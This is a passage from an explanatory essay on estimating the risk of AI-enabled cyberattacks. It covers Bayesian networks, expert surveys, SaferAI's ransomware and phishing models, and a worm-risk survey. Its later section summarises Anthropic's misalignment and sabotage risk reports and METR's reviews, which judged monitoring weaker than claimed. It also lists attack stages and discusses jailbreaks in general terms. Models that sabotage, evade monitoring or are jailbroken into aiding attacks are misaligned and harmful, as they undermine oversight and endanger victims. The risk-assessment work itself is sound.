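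These calculations run forward, from causes to harm. The same network can also work backward. Suppose the developer releases the model after the positive test, with the original safeguards, and an attack of this size follows. The probability that the model has the ability rises from 39% to

(0.3864 × 3.8%) / 1.775% = 83%

and the probability that the safeguards failed rises from 10% to 45%. Jackson and colleagues would do this before any attack occurs as well. They would set the last variable to an intolerable outcome and look at which causes become more probable, to find out what could push the developer over its limit.

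Evidence for one cause can also make another less probable, which *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) calls "explaining away". The intruder had a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance through a software flaw. Once we know that the intruder got in, the probability that the flaw worked rises to 0.20 / 0.44, or 45%. If investigators then find that the phishing succeeded, the probability for the flaw falls back to 20%.

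A network also helps to decide which numbers deserve more work. After the positive test, each increase of ten percentage points in the safeguards' failure probability adds about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk. Henrion showed that when calculating from causes to effects, an error in the probability of a cause can't produce a larger error in the probability of its effect, and that errors shrink along a chain of uncertain links.

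Backward calculations are more sensitive to the exact probabilities used, particularly when the evidence conflicts. The weather made Henrion's pathologist 95% sure of cold stress in the region. Cold stress would almost certainly have led to reports, but in the test case there were none. The probability of cold stress fell to 33% if the chance of no reports despite cold stress was set at 2.5%, but only to 67% if that chance was set at 10%. A developer could face the same difficulty if a model did well on a benchmark and badly in an expert trial.

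### Working back from the tolerance to targets

The people who run tests and maintain safeguards need targets that they can check without recalculating the network each time. Risk models can supply these as the paired indicator values that Campos and colleagues propose, and the example shows how to derive them. Let q be the probability that the model has the ability after testing, and f the probability that the safeguards fail. The risk, in per cent, stays within the tolerance if

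q × (2 + 18f) + (1 − q) × 0.5 ≤ 1

Solving for f gives the highest failure probability that the developer can accept:

f ≤ (0.5 / q − 1.5) / 18

| Probability of the ability after testing | Highest acceptable failure probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 2.8% |
| 33% | 0% |
| 39% | None is low enough |

A yes-or-no test can lead only to the top or bottom row. With a graded test, such as one that counts the steps a model completes on the simulated network TLO, each score would correspond to its own probability. The score is then the key risk indicator, and the matching failure probability is the target for the key control indicator.

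A developer can also read the table from right to left. If it can't get the failure probability below 10%, it should avoid models that are more than about 15% likely to have the ability. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in this position often, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers can mainly vary how capable their models are. If a developer can't meet the required control target, as in the bottom row, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it can.

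The failure probability still has to come from something measurable. For misuse, Campos and colleagues suggest the score on a benchmark of *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) or the number of successful jailbreaks per month. For theft of the model, they suggest graded security levels. None of these can go directly into the formula. Astra let through about 8.5% of adversarial requests, but that doesn't mean its safeguards had an 8.5% probability of failure. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker who could try a hundred times would almost certainly get past the refusals, although other safeguards might still stop the attack.

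The targets become stricter if several dangers share the same tolerance. If two independent kinds of attack each have a 0.6% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 1.2%. Campos and colleagues therefore describe the tolerance as a budget, and a developer could give a larger share of it to the capabilities it most wants to improve, such as coding. They propose setting the targets before the final training run and predicting the likely test scores from trends. This leaves more time to build safeguards, and there is less commercial pressure to lower the targets at that stage than just before a release.

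### Heat maps, trees, simulations and bands

Companies could use a simpler tool, such as a heat map, in which assessors label the likelihood and severity of each risk as low, medium or high and colour the combinations accordingly. Jackson and colleagues object that the labels are subjective and too coarse to follow small changes in a model's abilities. In the example, the positive test raised the risk from 0.83%, which is within the tolerance, to 1.78%, which is above it, but many people would label both figures low.

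A *fault tree* is more exact. It starts from an unwanted event and works back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could cause it. Simple versions treat those failures as independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI models succeed at each step half of the time on average. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. But suppose half of the models succeed at each step 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the attack now succeeds 26% of the time, because a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others.

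A network can represent dependence between the steps with a variable for the model's strength and an arrow from it to each step. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues consider such dependence likely, since a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. But they say most current risk models assume the steps are independent. A network solves this problem only if the modeller draws the extra arrows and someone can estimate the probabilities that go with them. Murray and colleagues keep fault trees as parts of a larger network.

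Jackson and colleagues also prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation alone, which they say typically needs historical data. The two methods are less opposed than this suggests, since simulations can also use experts' estimates, and SaferAI runs its simulations on a network. But a forward simulation lacks an easy way to enter new evidence and work out what it implies about the causes.

Wisakanto and colleagues would use less precise numbers because, they argue, exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. They also want to cover as many dangers as possible, and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question" to do so. In their method, assessors place each danger in one of six bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a band of likelihood. The bands span orders of magnitude. Networks are an optional addition for groups of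 dangers that depend on one another.

In the example, a band from 1% to 10% would contain the risk after the positive test (1.78%), the risk with worse safeguards (3.17%) and the risk with perfect safeguards (1.08%), so the developer could not tell from the band whether its safeguards were making a difference. But with bands, nobody would have to defend the claim that the risk is 1.08% and not 0.95%. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the tolerance, and the evidence about a new model would rarely be good enough to tell them apart.

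Advocates of networks acknowledge several limits. To show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, a modeller could include a separate copy of each variable for every month, but this would greatly increase the number of probabilities to estimate. The alternative is to keep the network simple and rebuild it often. Some of the 22 experts at the meeting behind the workshop paper doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

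Participants also pointed out that a model of a few chosen attacks may give only a lower bound on the total risk. If that bound is above the tolerance, the developer is exceeding the tolerance. The developer could still be exceeding it when the bound is below the tolerance, because the bound leaves out the risk from attacks that nobody modelled.

The participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models with different assumptions instead of a single authoritative one. Even if two networks give different estimates of the yearly damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both, and a developer could act on that. It is harder to tell whether the developer is within its tolerance, because that depends on the size of the risk and not just on the ranking of the safeguards.

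## The case for asking experts about the total risk directly

Developers could also skip the network and ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. They would show a panel everything known about a model, including test results, transcripts, safeguards and reports of misuse, and ask how likely the model is to cause more than, say, $1 billion in damage within a year. The experts could look up past losses or build small risk models of their own, but they would be free to depart from the results of any formula.

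A critic of SaferAI's method made this case to its researchers in a public exchange in 2026. The critic objected to deriving the risk from a fixed formula, but not to using models as an aid to thought. The critic wanted experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit calculations where these helped, so that others could audit them.

### What a product of narrow estimates can miss

SaferAI asks experts narrow questions about single steps of an attack, given a model's benchmark score. The critic expected better estimates from asking the same experts how much damage there will be, partly because they may know much more about a model than its scores. The critic doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of a model such as Mythos Preview. SaferAI agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its current risk models, and is working on adding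 simulated networks, transcripts and incident data.

The critic's main worry was that attackers and defenders react to each other. If one kind of attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it. Defenders who are losing a lot of money will spend more on security, and the easiest targets will run out. Companies or governments might intervene drastically if they saw very high damage coming.

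The earlier example of 100 groups making four attempts a year shows how much this can matter. In that example, one in 200 successful attempts causes more than $1 billion in damage. The changes below are invented.

| | Groups | Success rate | Expected attacks above $1 billion per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 100 | 1% | 0.02 |
| AI doubles the success rate | 100 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Profits then attract 100 more groups | 200 | 2% | 0.08 |
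| Defenders then improve their security | 200 | 0.5% | 0.02 |

An expert asked only about the success rate would answer 2%, and the formula would return 0.04. An expert asked about the total can also consider, if only roughly, how attackers and defenders would react. A modeller can add these reactions to the formula too, but has to think of them first. SaferAI leaves them out of its current models because it treats the inputs as independent and assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves. It could link the number of attacks to their profitability, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of that link, and a poor estimate might make the result less accurate than leaving the link out.

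The critic also distrusted agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on all the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modeller has settled that question for them. Two experts could both accept the 2% success rate, yet one might expect 0.08 attacks a year because more criminals will join in, and the other 0.02 because defenders will adapt. Anyone who saw only the product, 0.04, would not know that they disagreed.

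### Why SaferAI prefers narrow questions

Experts at SaferAI's workshops said that narrower questions were easier to think about. SaferAI also worries that experts asked about the total risk will have different events in mind. One may picture a gang extorting small firms and another a state attacking the power grid, so their answers will differ even if they agree on the risk of each. SaferAI has seen experts interpret even narrow questions differently. It acknowledges that this variety might help, since averaging over many people's assumptions could cover more possibilities, but it has not tested this.

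A network also shows where the risk comes from. If a panel puts the yearly risk at 2%, the developer still doesn't know whether to improve its refusals or its customer checks. It could ask the panel, but SaferAI thinks disagreements are easier to see when the structure is explicit.

None of this proves that the final number is more accurate. SaferAI concedes that combining the answers may cancel out the gains from asking narrow questions. If experts overestimate each of five steps by a fifth, the product is about two and a half times the true value. SaferAI cites elicitation studies from 1988 to 1996 in support of narrow questions, but says they are old and may not apply to this kind of modelling.

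*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) draws on more recent research, which has mixed results. Breaking up a question improves accuracy in some cases, because the parts can be easier to estimate than the whole. But simple models generally forecast as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are sparse. Extra inputs are often correlated, which amplifies errors, and each one adds a modelling choice that outsiders will find hard to check. These problems are a stronger argument against a network with dozens of poorly known variables than against a product of three or four factors.

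### A survey about computer worms

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI used both approaches. They studied *worms*, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and considered only those that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017, within two months after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack code developed by the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think either could have caused around $100 billion with modest changes to its code.

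The hardest part of making such a worm is writing an *elite exploit*, the survey's term for attack code that remotely takes control of widely used software, with high privileges and without the victim clicking on anything. The survey therefore compared two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI did not improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models and that there were no safeguards.

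Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people, and 21 took part in July and August 2025. Eight were experts on cybersecurity and AI, and 13 were *superforecasters*, people who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They received a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates. For the total risk, they estimated how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause more than $10 billion in damage, and how much damage to expect from all such worms. With the AI improvement, the median probability of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

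The same respondents also supplied numbers for a simple model with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability that its members could launch a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. They then combine the five resulting probabilities with an OR gate and multiply the result by the damage from an attack.

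Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two classes of attacker matter, criminals and states, and that an attack causes $10 billion in damage. Criminals have a 5% chance of being able to attack and a 60% chance of being willing, so their chance of attacking is 3%. For states, the figures are 80% and 5%, which gives 4%. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or 6.9%, and the expected damage is $0.69 billion. If AI raises the criminals' chance of being able to attack from 5% to 30%, their chance of attacking rises to 18%. The chance of at least one attack is then 21.3% and the expected damage is $2.13 billion, so AI has added $1.44 billion in expected damage.

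Given the study's estimates, the model implied that the AI improvement would add roughly $1–10 billion a year. The model counts only the first major attack, so this figure is not directly comparable with the tens of billions that respondents gave for the total. Halstead and Righetti left out later attacks because the first might prompt better security or inspire copycats, and they found such effects hard to model. The critic thought a formula would miss reactions of this kind. The researchers also supplied the damage figure themselves, so the model did not rely only on the respondents' views.

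Halstead and Righetti found that their own estimates of the risk and the medians of the two groups were generally of the same order of magnitude. Respondents disagreed much more about the components of the risk, particularly how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers were. In SaferAI's workshops, by contrast, experts had agreed more easily on the narrow questions.

Agreement on the total risk can be misleading if experts disagree about its components in ways that cancel out. One expert may think attackers have a 30% chance of being able to attack and a 20% chance of being willing, while another says 10% and 60%. Both arrive at 6%. But a safeguard that lowers the attackers' chance of being able to attack by ten percentage points would remove a third of the risk according to the first expert and all of it according to the second. A developer choosing safeguards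 would want to know about this disagreement, even if it didn't affect whether the developer was within its risk tolerance today.

The survey was a small pilot, and Halstead and Righetti treat its results as order-of-magnitude guides. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss and revise their answers. Many questions were about hypothetical situations, so nobody will be able to score those forecasts. A second round that ended in January 2026 drew only four experts and did not repeat the questions about total risk.

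The respondents also seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected AI to provide this much help with elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both forecasts conservative now that Anthropic has developed Mythos. They don't think AI has reached the level in their scenario, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

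This is a reason to be careful with panels that predict when an ability will arrive. The estimates of harm are less affected, because respondents were told to assume that the ability already existed. A developer could collect such estimates in advance for several levels of ability, then look up the relevant one after testing a new model instead of reconvening the panel.

Halstead and Righetti also asked how the total risk would change under two other release policies. In one, the developer kept the model on its own servers with safeguards. In the other, vetted defenders had unrestricted access for four months before anyone could download the model. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. So we can learn something about safeguards without a network, although every new combination of safeguards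 requires another question.

### Verdicts in Anthropic's risk reports

Even SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach to loss of control, where the routes to harm are harder to write down than the steps of a cyberattack. Anthropic relies mainly on written argument to assess the related danger of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that such actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

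In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, followed by an overall assessment of the risk. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that it has considered a sufficient range of threats. A Bayesian network would also split the argument into parts, but Anthropic rates most of the parts in words.

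Likelihoods expressed in words are hard to combine. Anthropic supports the claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It thinks each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on how independent they are.

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4 (20%) and that one line of evidence cuts them to 1 to 16 (about 6%). A second line of the same strength would cut them to 1 to 64 (about 1.5%) if it were independent of the first, but would leave them unchanged if it only repeated the first. Many people would call both 6% and 1.5% "very unlikely", although one is four times the other.

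In October 2026, METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

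The reviewers could thus accept the verdict while rejecting much of the argument for it. An advantage of direct judgment is that nobody had to calculate the risk from claims they didn't believe. But their reason for calling the risk low matters as much as the verdict. The risk could rise with the next, more capable model if it is low because current models are limited, but it might not if the safeguards are what keep it low. A developer that recorded only "low" would lose this information, and would have to decide what probability "low" stands for before comparing the verdict with a tolerance of 1% a year.

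Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much better access for a second review, on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A panel would likewise have to answer separate questions about the threshold and the total risk.

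Such judgments are hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for an accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Secrecy would also weaken a network, but if the developer published the network's structure, readers could at least fill in the missing numbers with their own and see whether the conclusion changed.

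### Comparing the two methods

SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the experts' totals to find where its models are unrealistic, but when the exchange took place it had lacked the time and the money to pay enough cybersecurity experts. Halstead and Righetti likewise suggest that a systematic gap between the two could mean that experts disagree with the model's structure. To learn which estimate was closer to the truth, researchers would still have to compare both with what happened later.

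A fair test would use questions that will have clear answers within months, such as how many ransomware attacks will cost companies in a certain country more than $1 million each in the next quarter. The researchers would give all the experts the same evidence and randomly divide them into three groups. The first group would estimate the total directly. The second would answer only the narrow questions, and the researchers would combine those answers using a network fixed beforehand, so that they could not adjust it until the result looked plausible. The third would see the network's result before estimating the total, which is closest to what the critic proposed. After many such questions, the researchers could see which approach had produced the most accurate probabilities.

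The test has to use fairly common events because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose one method puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack at 1% and the other puts it at 3%. The chance of ten years without such an attack is 90% under the first estimate and 74% under the second, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Common attacks are an imperfect substitute because governments and companies would probably react much more strongly to a catastrophe. The researchers should therefore include periods when attackers changed their methods or defenders caught up, because the critic would expect the network to do worst in those periods.

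If the experts who had seen the network's result were the most accurate, a developer could use the network to brief its panel and compare the panel's estimate with the developer's risk tolerance. If those experts did no better than the network alone, the developer could save the cost of a panel for most reviews and update the network with each new test result.

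## The networks built so far for AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI published results from nine networks, each for a different kind of cyberattack, along with the full estimates for one of them. A month later, the Berkeley researchers published a sketch of a network for phishing to show how one could be laid out.

### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI grades attackers on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND. OC1 is a hobbyist with a budget of up to $1,000, and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The last column gives the direction of change in expected yearly loss, compared with a world without AI, if attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI models of late 2025.

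| Attacker | Attack | Typical target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small business or regional bank | Rises |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Clinic, law firm or school | Rises |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Phishing for passwords to sell | Small or medium-sized business | Rises |
| Criminal group of about ten (OC3) | Flooding a service with traffic | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Rises |
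| Criminal group of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Small or medium-sized business | Rises |
| Criminal group of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware | Large company | Falls |
| Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Sabotage that cuts off power | Utility with about 500,000 customers | Rises |
| Leading cyber-capable institution (OC4) | Sabotage that cuts off power | Utility with 7–9 million customers | Rises |
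| Elite state unit (OC5) | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Large weapons manufacturer | Falls |

SaferAI included two sizes of ransomware victim and two sizes of utility to see whether AI would help attackers take on bigger targets.

All nine networks multiply the four factors from the earlier example: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. SaferAI breaks the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 "tactics", or objectives such as getting into a network or stealing data, and many techniques for achieving each one. The small-business ransomware model, for instance, leaves out "persistence" because a group that works quickly may not need long-term access.

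SaferAI decided against modelling attacks on one typical company network in much more detail because there is little data about specific networks and the results might not apply to companies with a different setup.

Each network has a benchmark score at the top, which records the hardest task an AI model can solve in a single attempt. SaferAI uses two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. Each factor that SaferAI links to AI depends on one of the two. A user who is unsure of a model's ability can spread the probability over several tasks. The attack steps are then correlated, and a simple fault tree misses this kind of dependence.

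### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

SaferAI's most fully documented network models ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. In this scenario, the attackers are a group of about ten people with around $1 million, who rent their ransomware from a supplier. They break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's data and encrypt its systems. They then demand money for the decryption keys and for keeping the data private.

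SaferAI first estimated the loss without AI. It assumed that ransomware suppliers have about 700 customers, 200 of which are professional groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those groups target businesses with 75 to 250 employees, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups.

SaferAI roughly estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. It got 150 from the time each attack takes, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going. It settled on 200. The second estimate assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%, which would raise that estimate to about 550.

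The 6.4% comes from nine steps. SaferAI treats two earlier ones, finding a target and obtaining the tools, as certain to succeed.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | BountyBench |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
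| Find the valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% | None |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Cybench |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% | None |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | None |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | None |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% | Cybench |

The steps form an AND gate, meaning the attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the nine probabilities. Each probability is conditional only on success at the previous step, which is enough if success at the previous step implies success at all the earlier ones.

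A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. SaferAI adds $165,000 for the ransom, because it assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The expected loss from all ten groups is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

SaferAI rounds the damage to $0.8 million and gets $102 million.

The model counts each attack as either a complete success or a complete failure. With these numbers, 128 of the 2,000 yearly attempts succeed. In another 32, the attackers steal the data but fail to encrypt the systems. The model assigns no damage to these, although the victims would still face extortion over the stolen data. SaferAI acknowledges that the model leaves out partial successes.

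To account for AI assistance, SaferAI asked experts to re-estimate ten numbers for each of five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. The ten numbers were the chances of success at the five steps that have a benchmark in the table, the chance that the victim pays, the number of groups, the number of attempts they make, the recovery cost and the size of the ransom. SaferAI left the other four steps at their original values because they already succeed at least 85% of the time. It doubts that the size of a ransom has much to do with either benchmark.

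For every number, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. SaferAI then fitted a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities it used a *Beta distribution*, which can't go below 0 or above 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of groups it used a *PERT distribution*, a version of the Beta with adjustable limits. If the lower limit is a, the most likely value m and the upper limit b, the mean of a PERT distribution is

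(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of groups is 10, and the fitted limits are 0 and 70. The mean is then (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or 18.3, almost twice the most likely value. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore understate the expected loss when they think very high values are possible.

SaferAI avoids this by simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because mixing one person's high estimates with another's low ones would make the results look less spread out than the experts' opinions are.

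SaferAI used human experts to estimate the effect of AI only for this network, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, it asked a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and it ran this network both ways for comparison. The simulated specialists' answers, drawn 100,000 times, gave these yearly losses for small-business ransomware:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
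|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so it can't be compared directly with a tolerance for a single bad year or a single large attack. The human experts expected AI to raise the loss by much more than the simulated experts did.

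### Where the extra risk comes from

AI from late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine networks, and by the largest factor in the one for amateur phishing. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The expected losses rose further when SaferAI assumed a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. In the network for the large utility, AI from late 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attack code, according to the simulated experts, but a model able to solve the hardest tasks probably could.

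SaferAI used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find out which factors were responsible. The general method switches the factors from their values without AI to their values with AI, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change that each switch makes. Here the order doesn't matter, because the loss is a product and SaferAI measures the changes on a logarithmic scale. A factor's contribution is simply

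log(value with AI / value without AI)

SaferAI converts each contribution to a percentage by dividing it by the sum of all the contributions' absolute values. In an invented example, AI increases the number of attackers by half, leaves their attempts unchanged, doubles their chance of success and reduces the damage per attack by a fifth. The expected loss becomes 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 2.4 times its old value. The contributions are 31% for the number of attackers, zero for attempts, 52% for success and −17% for damage.

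These percentages don't measure the size of the overall change. If AI raised the chance of success by 1% and changed nothing else, the chance of success would account for 100% of the change.

None of the four factors dominated across the nine networks. The same factor could account for most of the increase in loss in one network and reduce the loss in another. For data theft with bought passwords, AI at its late-2025 level did not improve the chance of success, but it increased the number of attacks more than in most of the other networks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' rationales were that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and that attackers would run short of infrastructure.

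The safeguard that helps most would depend on the kind of attack, so a developer can't draw a simple lesson from this, such as to limit how many requests each customer can make.

SaferAI also estimated how much each attack step contributed to the change in the chance of success. The five steps that mattered most were getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines, and causing the final damage. In the small-business ransomware network, SaferAI re-estimated only these five steps for AI, so the result partly follows from the design. The other four could still matter, because the chance of a successful attack would rise by about 71% if AI made them all certain to succeed.

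The bottlenecks changed as AI improved. SaferAI calls a step a bottleneck if attackers often fail at it after succeeding at every earlier step. According to the human experts, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025. Getting in was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it became less important once AI could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Spending a whole security budget on keeping intruders out might therefore be less useful against more capable AI.

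There was little sign that AI would draw ransomware groups towards larger companies. The number of groups attacking small businesses increased, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for utilities were mixed. Relative to the small utility, the large one faced more attackers but had a smaller increase in successful attacks.

SaferAI also found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty about the total loss. Better data on only one of them, such as the number of criminal groups, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

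### Why AI seemed to reduce the risk in two cases

The expected loss fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage. SaferAI offers two explanations.

The simulated experts lowered their estimates slightly for highly skilled attackers. Their rationale was that the AI tools of late 2025 might mislead such attackers or slow them down, but that the attackers could mostly avoid this. The expected loss is the product of the four factors, so small reductions compound. If each factor falls by 10%, the expected loss falls by 34%.

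The other explanation is that the simulated experts often replaced SaferAI's wide, lopsided ranges for the original values with narrower and more even ones. In the PERT example, the number of groups had a most likely value of 10, limits of 0 and 70, and a mean of 18.3. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 20, the mean drops to 10.8 and the expected loss falls by 41%, even though the expert has not said that AI makes any difference.

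The same problem affected individual factors in several of the other networks, but increases in other factors outweighed it. The seven increases may therefore be too small. SaferAI could test this by having the simulated experts also make the estimates for a world without AI, so that both estimates in each comparison came from the same source.

SaferAI calls its results illustrative and warns against using them directly for decisions without further validation, but thinks they can still help to rank risks and show the direction of change. That seems optimistic for the eight networks without human estimates, since in two of them the direction of change may be a by-product of how a language model fills in ranges. The probabilities for individual steps have better support. For small-business ransomware, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, though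 the two groups differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers.

### How much can be updated

SaferAI's networks can take in only some kinds of new evidence.

| New information | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| A new AI model solves harder benchmark tasks | Change the score and get a new yearly loss |
| Police break up several ransomware groups | Lower the number of groups by hand; the other factors stay the same |
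| Testers find abilities that the benchmarks don't cover | Nothing, without adding a variable |
| The developer improves its safeguards | Nothing, without adding a variable |
| Companies start using AI to defend themselves | Re-estimate the affected steps by hand |
| Investigators find out how far an intruder got | Very little, because the network can't reason from one step to another |

SaferAI acknowledges the problem in the last row. Its experts estimated the chance of each step only for cases in which the previous step had succeeded. Suppose investigators discover that an intruder who was running code on a company's computers also found its valuable systems, and want to know whether the intruder had gained administrator rights. The table of steps gives a 70% chance of gaining those rights and an 85% chance of finding the systems with them. The investigators also need the chance of finding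 the systems without them, which nobody estimated. If it were 20%, the intruder would have had administrator rights with probability

(0.7 × 0.85) / (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 91%

If it were 80%, the answer would be 71%. SaferAI did not need this number because it wanted only the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

The networks also have no separate variable for a model's ability. In the two-variable example near the beginning, the arrow ran from the ability to the test result, so the calculation could allow for a false positive. SaferAI's networks use the score in place of the ability, with arrows running from the score to the attack steps. If a model scores well because the answers leaked into its training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra, the network will treat the model as a more capable attacker unless the user adjusts the score.

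A second benchmark for the same step would make such errors easier to spot, but with five difficulty levels on each benchmark, the experts would have to make estimates for 25 combinations of levels instead of five levels. SaferAI suggests adding a hidden variable for the ability, with an arrow to each benchmark, which would bring its networks closer to the textbook design.

Safeguards would be easier to include. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, and proposes multiplying by the chance that they actually get it. This has to apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly loss is $100 million without AI and $300 million with unrestricted AI, and that attackers have a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. The expected loss is

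$100 million + 0.2 × $200 million = $140 million

Multiplying the whole $300 million by 20% would give $60 million, as if the safeguards had also stopped crimes that don't involve AI.

Incident data could improve the estimated probabilities of individual steps. The Beta distribution is convenient for this, because a modeller can add observed successes and failures to an expert's estimate, as in the earlier phishing example. But attackers rarely publicise their failures, and companies can report only the attacks they notice. It would also be hard to establish which AI model an attacker had used, which modellers need to know to estimate how much a given benchmark score matters.

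Even the forward calculation will stop being useful once models can solve the benchmark's hardest task. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best model already solved about 55% of Cybench. A network gives the same result for any two models that solve the hardest task, however much they differ in practice. The benchmark would need harder tasks, and the experts would have to estimate how the ability to solve each one would affect the attack.

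For now, SaferAI's networks mainly convert a benchmark score into an estimated yearly loss, with a wide range around it. That is more than a capability threshold provides, but much less than continuous monitoring, in which test results, incidents and changes to the safeguards would all change the estimate.

### The phishing sketch

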